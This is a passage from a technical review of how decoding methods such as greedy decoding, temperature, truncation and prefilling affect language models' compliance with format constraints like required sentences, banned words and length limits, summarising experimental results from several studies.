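There are other reasons to treat this result with caution. XTC has an option to protect chosen tokens, such as line breaks and the token that ends the reply. With that option on, it would spare some of the tokens that affect counts and layout, which much of IFEval tests. Weidmann and colleagues were also comparing their own method with a rival, and they chose T = 1.15 because it made the text about as varied as XTC did. They tested only one compressed model, and others may not show such a steep drop.

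### A required final sentence on thirteen models

La Rosa's own experiments cover more models, though they were meant mainly to measure accuracy. La Rosa tested 13 open instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, with reasoning modes off. Each model answered 50 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature and without truncation. La Rosa instructed the models to end each reply with a sentence in a set form, such as "The final answer is 26" or "The answer is (I)". The table shows the share of replies that contained this sentence for seven of the models, and the average for all 13.

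| Model | GSM8K, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | MMLU-Pro, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 87% | 45% | 79% | 63% | 13% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 68% | 68% | 59% | 93% | 91% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 98% | 94% | 97% | 97% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 79% | 71% | 71% | 67% | 39% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45% | 54% | 49% | 74% | 67% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 45% | 47% | 82% | 83% | 78% |
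| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Average of all 13 | 76% | 76% | 66% | 83% | 79% | 59% |

Temperature made little difference to most models' scores between 0.7 and 1.0. On MMLU-Pro, the scores of 11 of the 13 models changed by 7 points or less, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance with only 50 questions. The other two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, lost 16 and 18 points. At 1.3, several models' scores fell steeply, while others, such as Qwen3-4B's, hardly changed.

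The steep falls came mostly from replies that turned into strings of unrelated words and hit the token limit before reaching the final sentence, rather than from formatting slips. La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, label a sample of replies without showing it their temperatures. Of the Llama-3.1-8B replies that hit the limit, it labelled all eight at T = 1.3 as degenerate and all eight at T = 0.7 as coherent reasoning that was cut off. A higher limit would therefore have raised some of the compliance rates at T = 0.7, especially for OLMo-3-7B, which hit the limit on 47% of its MMLU-Pro replies.

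Compliance suffered more on MMLU-Pro, where replies were about twice as long as on GSM8K. At T = 1.3, Llama-3-8B wrote the required sentence in 94% of its GSM8K replies but only 65% of its MMLU-Pro replies. This is plausible when the required sentence comes at the end of a reply, because all the text before it has to stay coherent.

Temperature had almost no effect on some other failures. Qwen3-8B's rate on GSM8K stayed between 45% and 47% because it often put the answer in bold, which the checker did not accept. Mistral-7B left out the sentence in 26% to 32% of its GSM8K replies at every temperature. Changing the prompt or the checker would probably help these models more than changing the temperature.

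Post-training also mattered. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their post-training, but at T = 1.3 Hermes produced the sentence in 57% of MMLU-Pro replies and Llama in 13%. This fits Song and colleagues' evidence that post-training can change how much sampling matters.

La Rosa also ran greedy decoding on all 13 models but reports only its accuracy, not the share of replies with the required sentence. On MMLU-Pro, greedy decoding was more accurate than sampling at T = 0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B (54.0% against 47.8%) and less accurate for Gemma-3-12B (61.0% against 63.7%). Accuracy depends on both correct reasoning and a readable answer, so that share can't be worked out from these figures.

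The drops at 1.3 matter less in everyday use because common default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0. Truncation also helped where a model had broken down. At T = 1.3, min-p raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 7.0% to 39.5%. Most of the lost accuracy came from replies that never reached an answer, so min-p probably restored many of the required sentences too. At 0.7 and 1.0, truncation did not clearly improve the accuracy of models that were already stable.

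### Recent tests that include greedy decoding

A few papers from 2026 do compare greedy decoding with sampling on tasks that need well-formed output, and they disagree.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found that greedy decoding outperformed sampling in a test of whether models can turn tree-shaped expressions into text and then recover them. The paper compared greedy decoding with ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 on Phi-4, using five runs at each setting. The share of outputs that passed a "guard", apparently a check that they were usable, fell gradually from 89.6% with greedy decoding to 70.5% at T = 1.0. The share of expressions that survived the round trip fell from 35.7% to 13.9%, mostly above T = 0.4.

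Accuracy fell most on the more deeply nested expressions. At five levels it dropped from 34.6% to 12.7%, while at two levels it stayed between 53% and 63% throughout. This is what we would expect if each extra level adds tokens that must all be right. The result is good evidence that small risks of error compound in structured text, though it comes from one model and one unusual task.

*3DCodeBench* (2026) found little difference at ordinary temperatures. Three Gemini 3 models wrote programs that build three-dimensional objects, with three runs at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2.0. For the two stronger models, Flash and Pro, results at 0, 0.7 and 1.0 were indistinguishable in how many programs ran and how good the objects looked. Flash Lite did best at 0.7, and all three models did worst at 2.0. These models reason before they answer, which may change how temperature affects them, and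 a program can run without satisfying a particular format constraint.

Sampling did much better than greedy decoding in *Scrouting* (2026), which describes an agent trained to search a code repository and return the relevant files. On 450 tasks, the agent delivered a result in 21% of greedy runs and 72% of runs at T = 0.9. The sampled results were somewhat less complete, but the overall rate of finding the right files rose from 0.11 to 0.31.

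This case shows how greedy decoding can leave out a required element, although a missing result is not quite a format error. Suppose that at each of ten steps the agent has a 0.8 probability of searching again and a 0.2 probability of reporting a result. Under greedy decoding the agent never reports, while under sampling it reports by the tenth step with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. This would fit the paper's description of greedy decoding as making the agent reluctant to declare a result, although the real probabilities surely change from step to step.

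The most direct evidence against greedy decoding comes from *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand procedures. In one task, the model puts steps in order and a program reads the order from its reply. With Gemini 3 Flash, the program could not read 440 replies at T = 0, compared with 57 at T = 1.

Greedy decoding produced nearly eight times as many replies that the program could not use as sampling at T = 1 did, but accuracy scores alone would not reveal this difference. The model got the exact order right 58.7% of the time at T = 0 and 59.4% at T = 1. Either the unreadable replies were a small share of the total, or they came mostly on questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

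## How does decoding affect required openings and banned words?

Temperature can have opposite effects on compliance with required openings and banned words, even though a single token can decide whether either constraint is met. Requiring a sentence to begin with a certain word rules out nearly all first tokens, while banning a word can rule out just one token. A higher temperature makes the model's most likely token less likely, which hurts compliance if that token is the required opening and helps if it is the banned word.

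Suppose that at some step the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and 30 other tokens 0.01 each. The table shows the compliance rate at that step for three constraints.

| Decoding | Favourite is required | Favourite is banned | One of the other 30 is banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| T = 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 99.98% |
| T = 1 | 70% | 30% | 99% |
| T = 1.5 | 36% | 64% | 98% |

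Researchers have tested fairly directly how decoding affects required openings and bans on words the model is likely to produce. There is much less evidence on bans on unlikely words, where the chance of a violation is tiny at each step but the text may have hundreds of steps.

### Stories in which every sentence starts with "Ab"

Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for creative stories in which each sentence begins with a word that starts with "Ab", such as "Above" or "Abruptly". They expected the best decoder to be close to greedy at the start of each sentence and less greedy elsewhere, so they built one that can change its temperature from token to token.

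A small three-layer neural network, attached to the language model, chooses the temperature for each token. The model's own weights stay unchanged. At each step, the network takes the internal state from which the model computes its token scores and assigns a probability to each of six temperatures: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The decoder then picks the next token at the most probable temperature.

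The researchers trained the network on preferences between whole stories. For each title they generated 16 stories, drawing the temperatures at random according to the network's probabilities. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored each story for quality. Among the four best-scoring stories, the researchers chose the one with the largest share of "Ab" sentences. Among the four worst, they rejected the one with the smallest share. Training then made the temperatures behind the chosen story more probable and those behind the rejected story less probable. The paper's default loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

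loss = −log σ(β log P(chosen temperatures) − β log P(rejected temperatures))

P is the probability the network assigns to the full sequence of temperatures used in a story, β is a constant, and the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen sequence becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

This procedure does not mark the tokens that the constraint depends on, but the trained network assigned an average temperature of 0.21 to the first token of a sentence and 0.55 to the others. This is good evidence that the constraint depends on the first tokens here, and that low temperatures at those positions help.

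The researchers then compared the network's stories with those generated at each fixed temperature. The columns below show how often the network's stories had the larger share of "Ab" sentences and how often they had the higher ArmoRM score.

| Fixed temperature | Network's win rate on the "Ab" rule | Network's win rate on story quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy) | 50.95% | 52.55% |
| 0.2 | 53.70% | 49.50% |
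| 0.4 | 58.05% | 48.25% |
| 0.6 | 68.05% | 41.05% |
| 0.8 | 77.85% | 36.45% |
| 1.0 | 87.80% | 31.50% |

Ties probably count as half a win, as they do in the paper's comparisons on mathematics problems, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the two decoders follow the rule equally well. The test apparently used 1,000 titles. With that many, the result against greedy decoding is close enough to 50% that it could be due to chance, but the results against the higher temperatures are too far from 50% for that. Greedy decoding therefore seems to follow the rule about as well as the trained network, and much better than sampling at T = 1, although the paper does not compare the fixed temperatures with one another.

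These win rates do not show how large the differences in compliance were. If the network complied in ten sentences out of ten, it would win every comparison whether sampling complied in nine or only one. The experiment also covers just one opening and one fairly small model.

ArmoRM scored the stories for quality against a prompt that left out the "Ab" rule, so a story that ignored the rule could read more naturally and score higher. Dhuliawala and colleagues give this as the reason the network's quality win rate falls as the fixed temperature rises. On stories without the rule, a version of the network trained on several tasks won 54.4% of comparisons against greedy decoding but 47.25% against T = 1. T = 1 therefore seems to suit free stories best, although it was the worst setting when each sentence needed a particular opening.

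Low temperatures at the start of a sentence did not guarantee compliance. In the one sample story the paper prints, seven of the ten sentences, excluding a line of quoted speech, begin with an "Ab" word. The other three begin with "Around", "Amidst" and "And". Either the network allowed too much randomness at those points, or the model's most probable token was wrong, in which case greedy decoding would have failed there too.

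Later papers develop the idea of choosing decoding settings token by token. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) describes a system that predicts the temperature and top-p threshold for each token and typically adds only 1–2% to generation time. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that a learned choice among four temperature settings beat both greedy decoding and a fixed mixture of the same settings. Its tasks did not test format constraints, so it adds little evidence on required openings.

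Using greedy decoding for the first token after each full stop and sampling the rest is simpler and might work as well for the "Ab" rule. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared their network only with fixed temperatures, so their experiment can't show whether the training was necessary.

When only the reply itself must begin with a set phrase, such as "In short", sampling can break the constraint only in the first few tokens. Sampling should therefore reduce compliance much less than in a story where every sentence must meet the constraint, and prefilling the phrase can prevent the reduction entirely.

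### When the banned word is the natural answer

The most useful experiment on banned words is in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026). Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and banned the natural answer to each. In a typical prompt, the model was told to name the capital of France in exactly one English word without using "Paris". The questions included idioms with a missing word, facts, common-sense questions and invented surreal sentences. Rana kept a question only if another model, which was not shown the intended answer, gave the same word.

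For each question, the experiment used one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. An answer broke the ban if it contained the forbidden word as a whole word, regardless of case.

Rana also measured how strongly the model favoured the word before any ban. This baseline probability, P0, is the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden word when the prompt does not forbid it:

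P0 = sum over spellings v of P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The spellings cover different capitalisation, with and without a leading space. The second factor makes "Paris" count but not "Parisian".

Across the 40,000 samples, the chance of breaking the ban rose with P0, and Rana fitted this curve:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

The curve gives a violation rate of 5% when P0 is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. It describes averages well but single questions poorly, because violation rates varied widely among questions with the same P0.

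The paper focuses on P0 and the model's internal workings, but its counts also let readers compare greedy decoding with sampling. The rows for mid-range P0 and for all questions combine Rana's groups, weighted by size.

| P0 | Questions | Greedy answers that break the ban | Samples that break the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 6.2% (62) | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 593 | 20.9% (124) | 19.6% |
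| 0.8 or more | 903 | 48.5% (438) | 43.9% |
| All | 2,500 | 25.0% (624) | 22.7% |

Greedy decoding did slightly worse in every row. The 4.6-point gap at high P0 is probably real, but the gaps in the other two groups are small enough to be due to chance. Neither method is reliable when the model strongly favours the forbidden word, because both produce it nearly half the time.

The gap probably exists because the banned word often remains the most probable token even after the ban lowers its probability, so only sampling can avoid it.

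Rana's other measurements support this explanation. Among questions with P0 of 0.8 or more, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by only 0.19 on average when the greedy answer broke the ban. Since P0 can't exceed 1, the word's average probability was then at most 0.81, so sampling should avoid it at least 19% of the time. When the greedy answer complied, the instruction lowered the probability by 0.90 on average, so sampling should produce the word at most 10% of the time.

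Sampling should therefore gain at least 0.485 × 0.19, or 9.2 points, on the questions that greedy decoding fails. It should lose at most 0.515 × 0.10, or 5.2 points, on the others. Its net advantage should be at least 4 points, close to the measured 4.6. The calculation is approximate because it ignores top-p and any words after the first.

### What happens inside the model

Rana traced the difference between kept and broken bans to the last 6 of the model's 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result at the current position. For questions with high P0, the final layer's feed-forward part raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 when the greedy answer broke the ban and by 9.7 when it kept it. The attention part lowered the score by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

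Rana tested whether these layers carry the effect of the ban by replacing their internal state with the state from a run without the ban. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the greedy answer had complied, but lowered it by up to 0.15 when the greedy answer had used the word. The decrease suggests that in some of those cases the ban had made the word more likely.

Other researchers have looked for this backfiring effect, often called the white bear effect because people told not to think of a white bear find it hard not to. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it, especially when related distracting text followed the instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a weaker version. A forbidden concept was easier to detect in the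 model's internal state than one absent from the prompt, but harder to detect than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it.

In Rana's experiment, the ban backfired, raising the forbidden word's probability, in 27% of the cases where greedy decoding failed and in 13% of those where it complied. Most failures came from a ban that lowered the probability too little. Backfiring was typical when P0 was below 0.2. In the 62 greedy failures in that range, naming the word raised its probability by an average of 0.41, so greedy decoding often produced a word that the model would probably not have used without the ban.

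Rana suggests describing the forbidden category, such as "any cities", instead of naming the word, but has not tested this. It might help where the ban backfires, though not where the model strongly favours the word anyway.

These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, in a corrected version of the paper for which Rana reran every experiment. The task is also unusually favourable to sampling, because the forbidden word is often the model's most likely output and a one-word answer gives sampling few chances to produce it. If "very" is banned in a reply about the tides, however, it is rarely the most likely next word, and the reply may run to hundreds of tokens.

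### Banned words in longer descriptions

The party game Taboo offers a somewhat more realistic test. A player describes a target word for others to guess, without using certain forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave language models 194 Italian Taboo cards and asked them to describe each target word in up to 30 words. In the prompt, they also banned words that shared a root with a forbidden word.

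The researchers tested two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before the answer. All runs used greedy decoding. The results show how often a short text generated this way breaks a ban and how much other methods help, but not whether sampling would do better or worse.

Alongside the prompt with the ban, the researchers tried two ways of blocking words during generation. Before the model starts, the first method blocks every token that could belong to a forbidden word. The second lets the model finish each word and then checks it. If the word is forbidden, the decoder goes back to the start of that word, blocks its first token at that position only, and continues.

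In each table cell, the number before the slash is the share of descriptions that contained an exact match for a forbidden word. The number after it is the share that contained only a variant with the same root.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | 52.1% / 12.3% | 55.2% / 14.9% | 45.9% / 17.5% |
| Ban in the prompt | 2.6% / 4.6% | 16.0% / 8.7% | 1.0% / 0.5% |
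| Tokens blocked in advance | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Each finished word checked | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% |

The prompt alone prevented most violations, even though the models would otherwise have used a forbidden word or a variant in well over half of their descriptions. It worked better than in Rana's experiment, probably in part because there are many ways to write a description without a given word, while a question about the capital of France has few good one-word answers once "Paris" is forbidden.

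When the prompt contained the ban, Gemma used same-root variants more often than the exact forbidden words, so an exact-match checker would have missed more than half of Gemma's violations. Human players also used variants more often than exact words. Of their 39 spontaneous descriptions, 97.4% avoided the exact words, but only 82.1% avoided the variants as well.

With the ban in the prompt, turning on reasoning reduced the share of gpt-oss-20b's descriptions with any violation from 24.7% to 1.5%. Some of that improvement may come from a repetition penalty of 1.2, which the researchers applied only when reasoning was on. Such a penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. If it also covered the prompt, which lists the banned words, it would have directly made the model less likely to use them.

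Blocking removed nearly all the violations, but without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word itself in 17.5% of its blocked descriptions, compared with 3.1% when the ban was only in the prompt. The instructions had not explicitly forbidden the target word, but using it ruins the game. The blocked descriptions were otherwise quite useful. Human players guessed the target from 38% of them, compared with 23% of the prompted ones, though this part of the study was small.

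Blocking tokens in advance can also remove many harmless words. On one card, a forbidden phrase contained the common Italian words "per" and "la", so the method blocked 2,171 tokens, including ordinary prepositions. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives an English example in which the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", so blocking the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it.

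The method from Paech and colleagues waits until the whole banned word or phrase has appeared, then goes back, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. In story writing with Gemma 3 12B, it removed every phrase on a list of 8,000 without lowering the quality score. Simple token blocking with a list of that size cut the score from about 68 to 28 out of 100. However, going back reduced generation speed by 69% to 96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 phrases. A ban on one or two words should slow it far less. Paech and colleagues also say that asking a model to avoid certain words has limited effect, but they did not include a prompt-only condition in their comparison.

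### Why longer texts should favour greedy decoding

In the table at the start of this section, sampling at T = 1 has a 99% chance of avoiding an unlikely banned word at one step. If the text contains 100 such steps, the chance of avoiding it throughout is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of avoiding it throughout is 98% at T = 0.5 and 12% at T = 1.5. Greedy decoding complies as long as the banned word never becomes the most probable token.

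The risk is lower in real texts than in this example, because most words are plausible at only a few positions. "Very" is likely only where an adjective or adverb could follow. Truncation also reduces the risk. With the probabilities in the example, min-p with a threshold of 0.1 removes every token with a probability below 0.07, so the banned word could never appear. Top-p 0.9 keeps the most likely token and 20 of the other 30, so the banned word might still be among them.

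Truncation offers less protection at high temperatures. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), top-p 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2, while min-p 0.1 kept 1 and 14. These sets grow because most inference software applies the temperature before truncating. Truncating at T = 1 and applying the higher temperature afterwards keeps them small.

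Greedy decoding is also more likely to break a word ban in a longer reply, because each new sentence is another place where the banned word could become the model's first choice, particularly if the topic calls for it. A long greedy reply about the tides may well avoid "very", but it is much less likely to avoid "Moon". In long texts, the advantage of greedy decoding over sampling should therefore be largest for words that are never the model's first choice.

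The model may also follow an instruction less well as the text grows. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked models for texts of 5 to 500 sections, with constraints on some of the sections. Most models did well on texts of up to 50 sections, but in the 500-section task, no model produced more than 40 of the 100 constrained sections. The experiment does not show whether a different decoding strategy would have helped.

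No published test seems to ban an ordinary word and vary both the decoding method and the length of the text. The closest is *The Communication Bottleneck*, which found the best accuracy at temperature 0. Its models had to turn mathematical expressions into word problems of two or three sentences without using symbols such as "+" and "*" anywhere in the text.

But accuracy there depends on whether a model can recover the original expression from the word problem, so sampling could have lowered accuracy without producing any banned symbols. The result fits the idea that small risks add up, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from banned tokens.

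Scores on much longer outputs can fall steeply at high temperatures. Roush and colleagues tested models on tasks such as turning a web page into a table, with outputs of up to 8,000 tokens and fixed scoring rules. At T = 1.5, the score was 13% with top-p and 3% without truncation. With either of two stricter truncation rules, it was about 30%, the same as at T = 1. In a separate test of coding agents, which issue many commands in a row, agents using top-p 0.9 solved 46% of the tasks at T = 1 and none at T = 1.5, while agents using min-p solved 46% at T = 1 and 48% at T = 1.5.

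Roush and colleagues attribute such failures to small sampling errors that accumulate, each making the next more likely. If that is right, the calculation for 100 steps underestimates the risk at high temperatures, because it assumes a constant risk per step. At T = 1, however, the choice of truncation rule made little difference on most of their tests. Their main comparisons did not include greedy decoding, so they do not show how much it would gain over sampling at that temperature.

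## How does decoding affect sentence counts and length limits?

A lower temperature can bring replies closer to a requested length, but it can't help much when a model's typical reply is too long or too short. A count depends on the whole text, unlike a ban on a word, so the model has to track how much it has written and stop in time. Sampling can vary the wording as long as the text ends in the right place.

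Suppose a reply must have exactly three sentences, and after each sentence the model either stops or continues. If the model tracks the count, the probability of stopping might be 0.05 after each of the first two sentences and 0.7 after the third. Sampling at T = 1 then complies with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 63%. The rate rises to 84% at T = 0.5 and to 100% with greedy decoding.

If a model asked for exactly three sentences doesn't track the count, its probability of stopping might be 0.3 after every sentence. Sampling then complies 15% of the time at T = 1 and 11% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding always runs past the third sentence, because continuing is always more likely than stopping.

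### Temperature and prefilling

In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct summarise video transcripts in 50 words or in one sentence. They tried three temperatures, each with and without prefilling.

A chat model normally begins its reply straight after a marker that opens its turn. With prefilling, the software places words after that marker, and the model continues from them as if it had written them. Retkowski and Waibel used words that restated the instruction, similar to "Here is a summary in 50 words:". The decoder doesn't choose the prefilled words, so the temperature can't affect them, but they change the probabilities of all the tokens that follow.

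A summary met the word target if it was within 10% of the target length, or 45 to 55 words for a target of 50. The number of sentences had to match exactly. The word counter splits text at apostrophes and decimal points, so "don't" counts as two words.

In the table, the number after "±" is the spread, apparently the standard deviation, which measures how far lengths typically lie from their average.

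| Prefilled? | T | Words | Within 45–55 words | Sentences | Exactly one sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.3 | 50.9 ± 11.3 | 79.2% | 1.02 ± 0.10 | 98.8% |
| No | 0.7 | 52.7 ± 16.6 | 75.6% | 1.05 ± 0.41 | 97.5% |
| No | 1.0 | 55.0 ± 24.2 | 71.7% | 1.11 ± 0.69 | 95.2% |
| Yes | 0.3 | 49.6 ± 4.7 | 80.4% | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 99.3% |
| Yes | 0.7 | 49.6 ± 4.9 | 79.7% | 1.01 ± 0.11 | 99.2% |
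| Yes | 1.0 | 49.6 ± 5.3 | 78.8% | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 99.3% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced compliance much more without prefilling than with it. Compliance with the word target fell by 7.5 points without prefilling (from 79.2 to 71.7) and by 1.6 points with it (from 80.4 to 78.8). Compliance with the one-sentence target fell by 3.6 points without prefilling and did not fall with it. Prefilling therefore helped more at the higher temperature, raising compliance with the word target by 7.1 points at T = 1.0 and by 1.2 points at T = 0.3.

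These differences are probably real. If each setting covered all 19,299 transcripts in the dataset, chance would typically move a rate near 80% by only about 0.3 points.

The experiment did not include greedy decoding. The trend suggests that it would do about as well as T = 0.3 or slightly better, unless it fell into endless repetition, which would exceed any upper limit. With prefilling, greedy decoding seems to have little left to gain.

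The spreads suggest that sampling made a few summaries extremely long but left most fairly close to the target length. Without prefilling at T = 1.0, the summaries missed the target by an average of 8.9 words, and their lengths had a spread of 24.2 words. If the lengths had followed a bell curve with that spread, the average miss would have been about 20 words. The few very long summaries would also help explain why the average length rose with temperature.

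Prefilling appears to have prevented most of the very long summaries, possibly because it fixes the first few tokens, where sampling might otherwise start a different kind of reply. Retkowski and Waibel did not test this explanation.

### When the typical length is wrong

A model can miss a length target because of bias, meaning its average length is off, or spread, meaning its lengths vary too much around the average. Lowering the temperature mainly reduces the spread. The table shows the share of replies to one prompt that comply with a limit of 45 to 55 words, assuming their lengths follow a bell curve.

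| Average length | Spread of 10 words | Spread of 5 words | Spread of 2.5 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 words | 38% | 68% | 95% |
| 60 words | 24% | 16% | 2% |

A narrower spread of reply lengths brings nearly every reply into the accepted range when the average length is right. It reduces compliance when the average is 60, because only unusually short replies comply and a narrower spread removes them.

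Llama-3-8B-Instruct's summaries were close to the target length on average when the target was 50 words, but much too short when it was 200. With prefilling and T = 0.7, its 200-word summaries averaged 169.8 words, below the minimum of 180, and only 26.8% complied. A lower temperature might well have reduced compliance further, but Retkowski and Waibel did not vary the temperature for that target.

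They instead corrected the bias by asking for 250 words to get 200, which raised the average to 209.3 and compliance to 49.5%. The spread was then 29.9 words, so a lower temperature could then have helped. If lengths followed a bell curve with that average, cutting the spread to 10 words would raise compliance to about 86%.

The same kind of correction reduced compliance from 84.0% to 61.7% where the bias was small. Asking for 113 words to get 100 raised the average length from 97.9 to 107.3.

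Bias also depends on the unit of length. When Retkowski and Waibel asked for 50 tokens, the summaries averaged 136 tokens, and fewer than 1% complied. When they asked for 150 characters, 7.0% complied, compared with 52.1% when they asked for 24 words, which is about the same length.

Sentence counts were much easier. The model wrote exactly three sentences in 98.6% of cases when asked for three, and exactly eight in 84.6% when asked for eight. For three-sentence summaries like these, a better decoding strategy could raise compliance by at most 1.4 percentage points. But a sentence limit doesn't guarantee a short text, since the one-sentence summaries averaged about 50 words.

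The choice of model can matter far more than temperature. Among the six models that Retkowski and Waibel compared, compliance with the 50-word target ranged from 14.5% for Mistral-Nemo to 93.1% for Llama-3.2-11B.

Each prompt can also bias length differently. Lowering the temperature makes repeated summaries of one transcript more alike, but their typical length may still be 43 words for one transcript and 57 for another. Even greedy decoding would leave this variation between transcripts, which may partly explain why, with prefilling, the spread fell only from 5.3 words at T = 1.0 to 4.7 at T = 0.3.

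### Can models count their own words?

Models often miss exact counts even when decoding involves little randomness. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at 82.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached 62.7%.

Six of the eleven models, all run at T = 0.2, were also tested with a rule that accepted any answer of 8 to 12 words. Their average compliance was 47% on the exact counts and 89.4% on the range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 58.3% to 100%. The models were therefore usually close to the right length. Randomness can't explain most of the misses at this low temperature.

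Wording the instruction as "Avoid using any number of words other than N" also lowered the eleven models' average from 49.5% to 28.9%, a bigger change than any in Retkowski and Waibel's temperature experiment.

*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) directly compared greedy decoding and sampling on exact counts in a text-to-speech model. The model produced the right number of repetitions in 11.1% of greedy outputs and 8.3% of sampled ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

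Several other studies suggest that models comply poorly because they don't know how much they have written. In *LIFEBENCH*, the benchmark for length instructions, Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models on targets from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters for Chinese. For exact targets, the score depends on the relative error d, which is negative when the reply is too short:

score = 100 × exp(5d) if d < 0, and 100 × exp(−2d) otherwise

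A reply that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60, and the best, o3-mini, averaged 75.4. When the instruction gave only an upper limit, 19 models scored above 90. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers also asked each model to add a word count to its reply. In the examples they highlight, the count was too low when a reply exceeded a short target and too high when a reply fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat's count matched the requested number even when its reply had a different length.

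In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 summaries from three models, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens, then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. The errors in the models' estimates grew as the summaries got longer. The Qwen3 models also controlled length better where they estimated it better, although this correlation alone can't establish that poor counting causes poor compliance.

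The next experiment provides stronger evidence. A program paused the model after each sentence and inserted the current count into the text. For summaries of government reports, Qwen3-8B then wrote the exact number of sentences 79.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% under ordinary prompting. The share of summaries within 10 words of a word target rose from 6.1% to 47.5%. All runs used T = 0.8 and top-p 0.95, so the gains did not come from less random sampling.

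*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models to meet length targets and to count the words in their own output. Length scores rose by an average of 20.9 points. But the strongest rival training method came within 4.6 points of this result, so most of the gain probably came from rewarding the right length rather than from the counting exercise.

### Writing with a countdown

A simpler method is to put the count in the text. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) told models to write a descending number before every word. A five-word answer about the tides would look like "5 The 4 Moon 3 mostly 2 drives 1 tides 0". A program then removes the numbers.

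The model no longer has to track how many words it has written, because the latest number shows how many remain. Stopping also becomes easy, since zero always comes after the word marked 1.

Xie and Lee report a compliance rate of 99% in their introduction, but their main results for GPT-4.1 are somewhat lower. The countdown raised exact compliance from 1.9% to 94.2% on open-ended texts of 1 to 1,000 words, and compliance reached about 96% on news summaries.

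GPT-4.1 ran at T = 1.0 in the open-ended test. For a 500-word text, a success rate of 94.2% means about one counting error per 8,000 words. A model can therefore count very accurately under ordinary sampling when the count is visible to it. The test did not include greedy decoding, which would have had little room to improve on this result.

On MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied requests with length targets, the countdown lowered GPT-4.1's quality score from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model was asked to write a normal draft first and then rewrite it with the countdown, the score rose to 5.33, with exact compliance of 66.9%. For the countdown alone, the paper reports 74.9% compliance on this test in its tables but 96.3% in its text.

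Some models benefit less. In the open-ended test, o4-mini improved only from 41.6% to 51.2%, and it sometimes refused or cut its answer short after a few numbers. On another benchmark, most of the remaining errors across models were texts that came out one word short because the model had joined a number to its word.

### Steering length one token at a time

Ordinary decoding chooses tokens without an estimate of how long the rest of the text will be. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict the remaining length and used its predictions to choose tokens.

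For training, they sampled complete replies and calculated a value at each position from the number of tokens remaining, n:

value = −(1 − γ^n)

Here γ is a constant slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, the value is −0.10 with 10 tokens left and −0.63 with 100 left, and it approaches zero as the reply nears its end. The second model learns to predict this value from the text so far, without human-labeled data.

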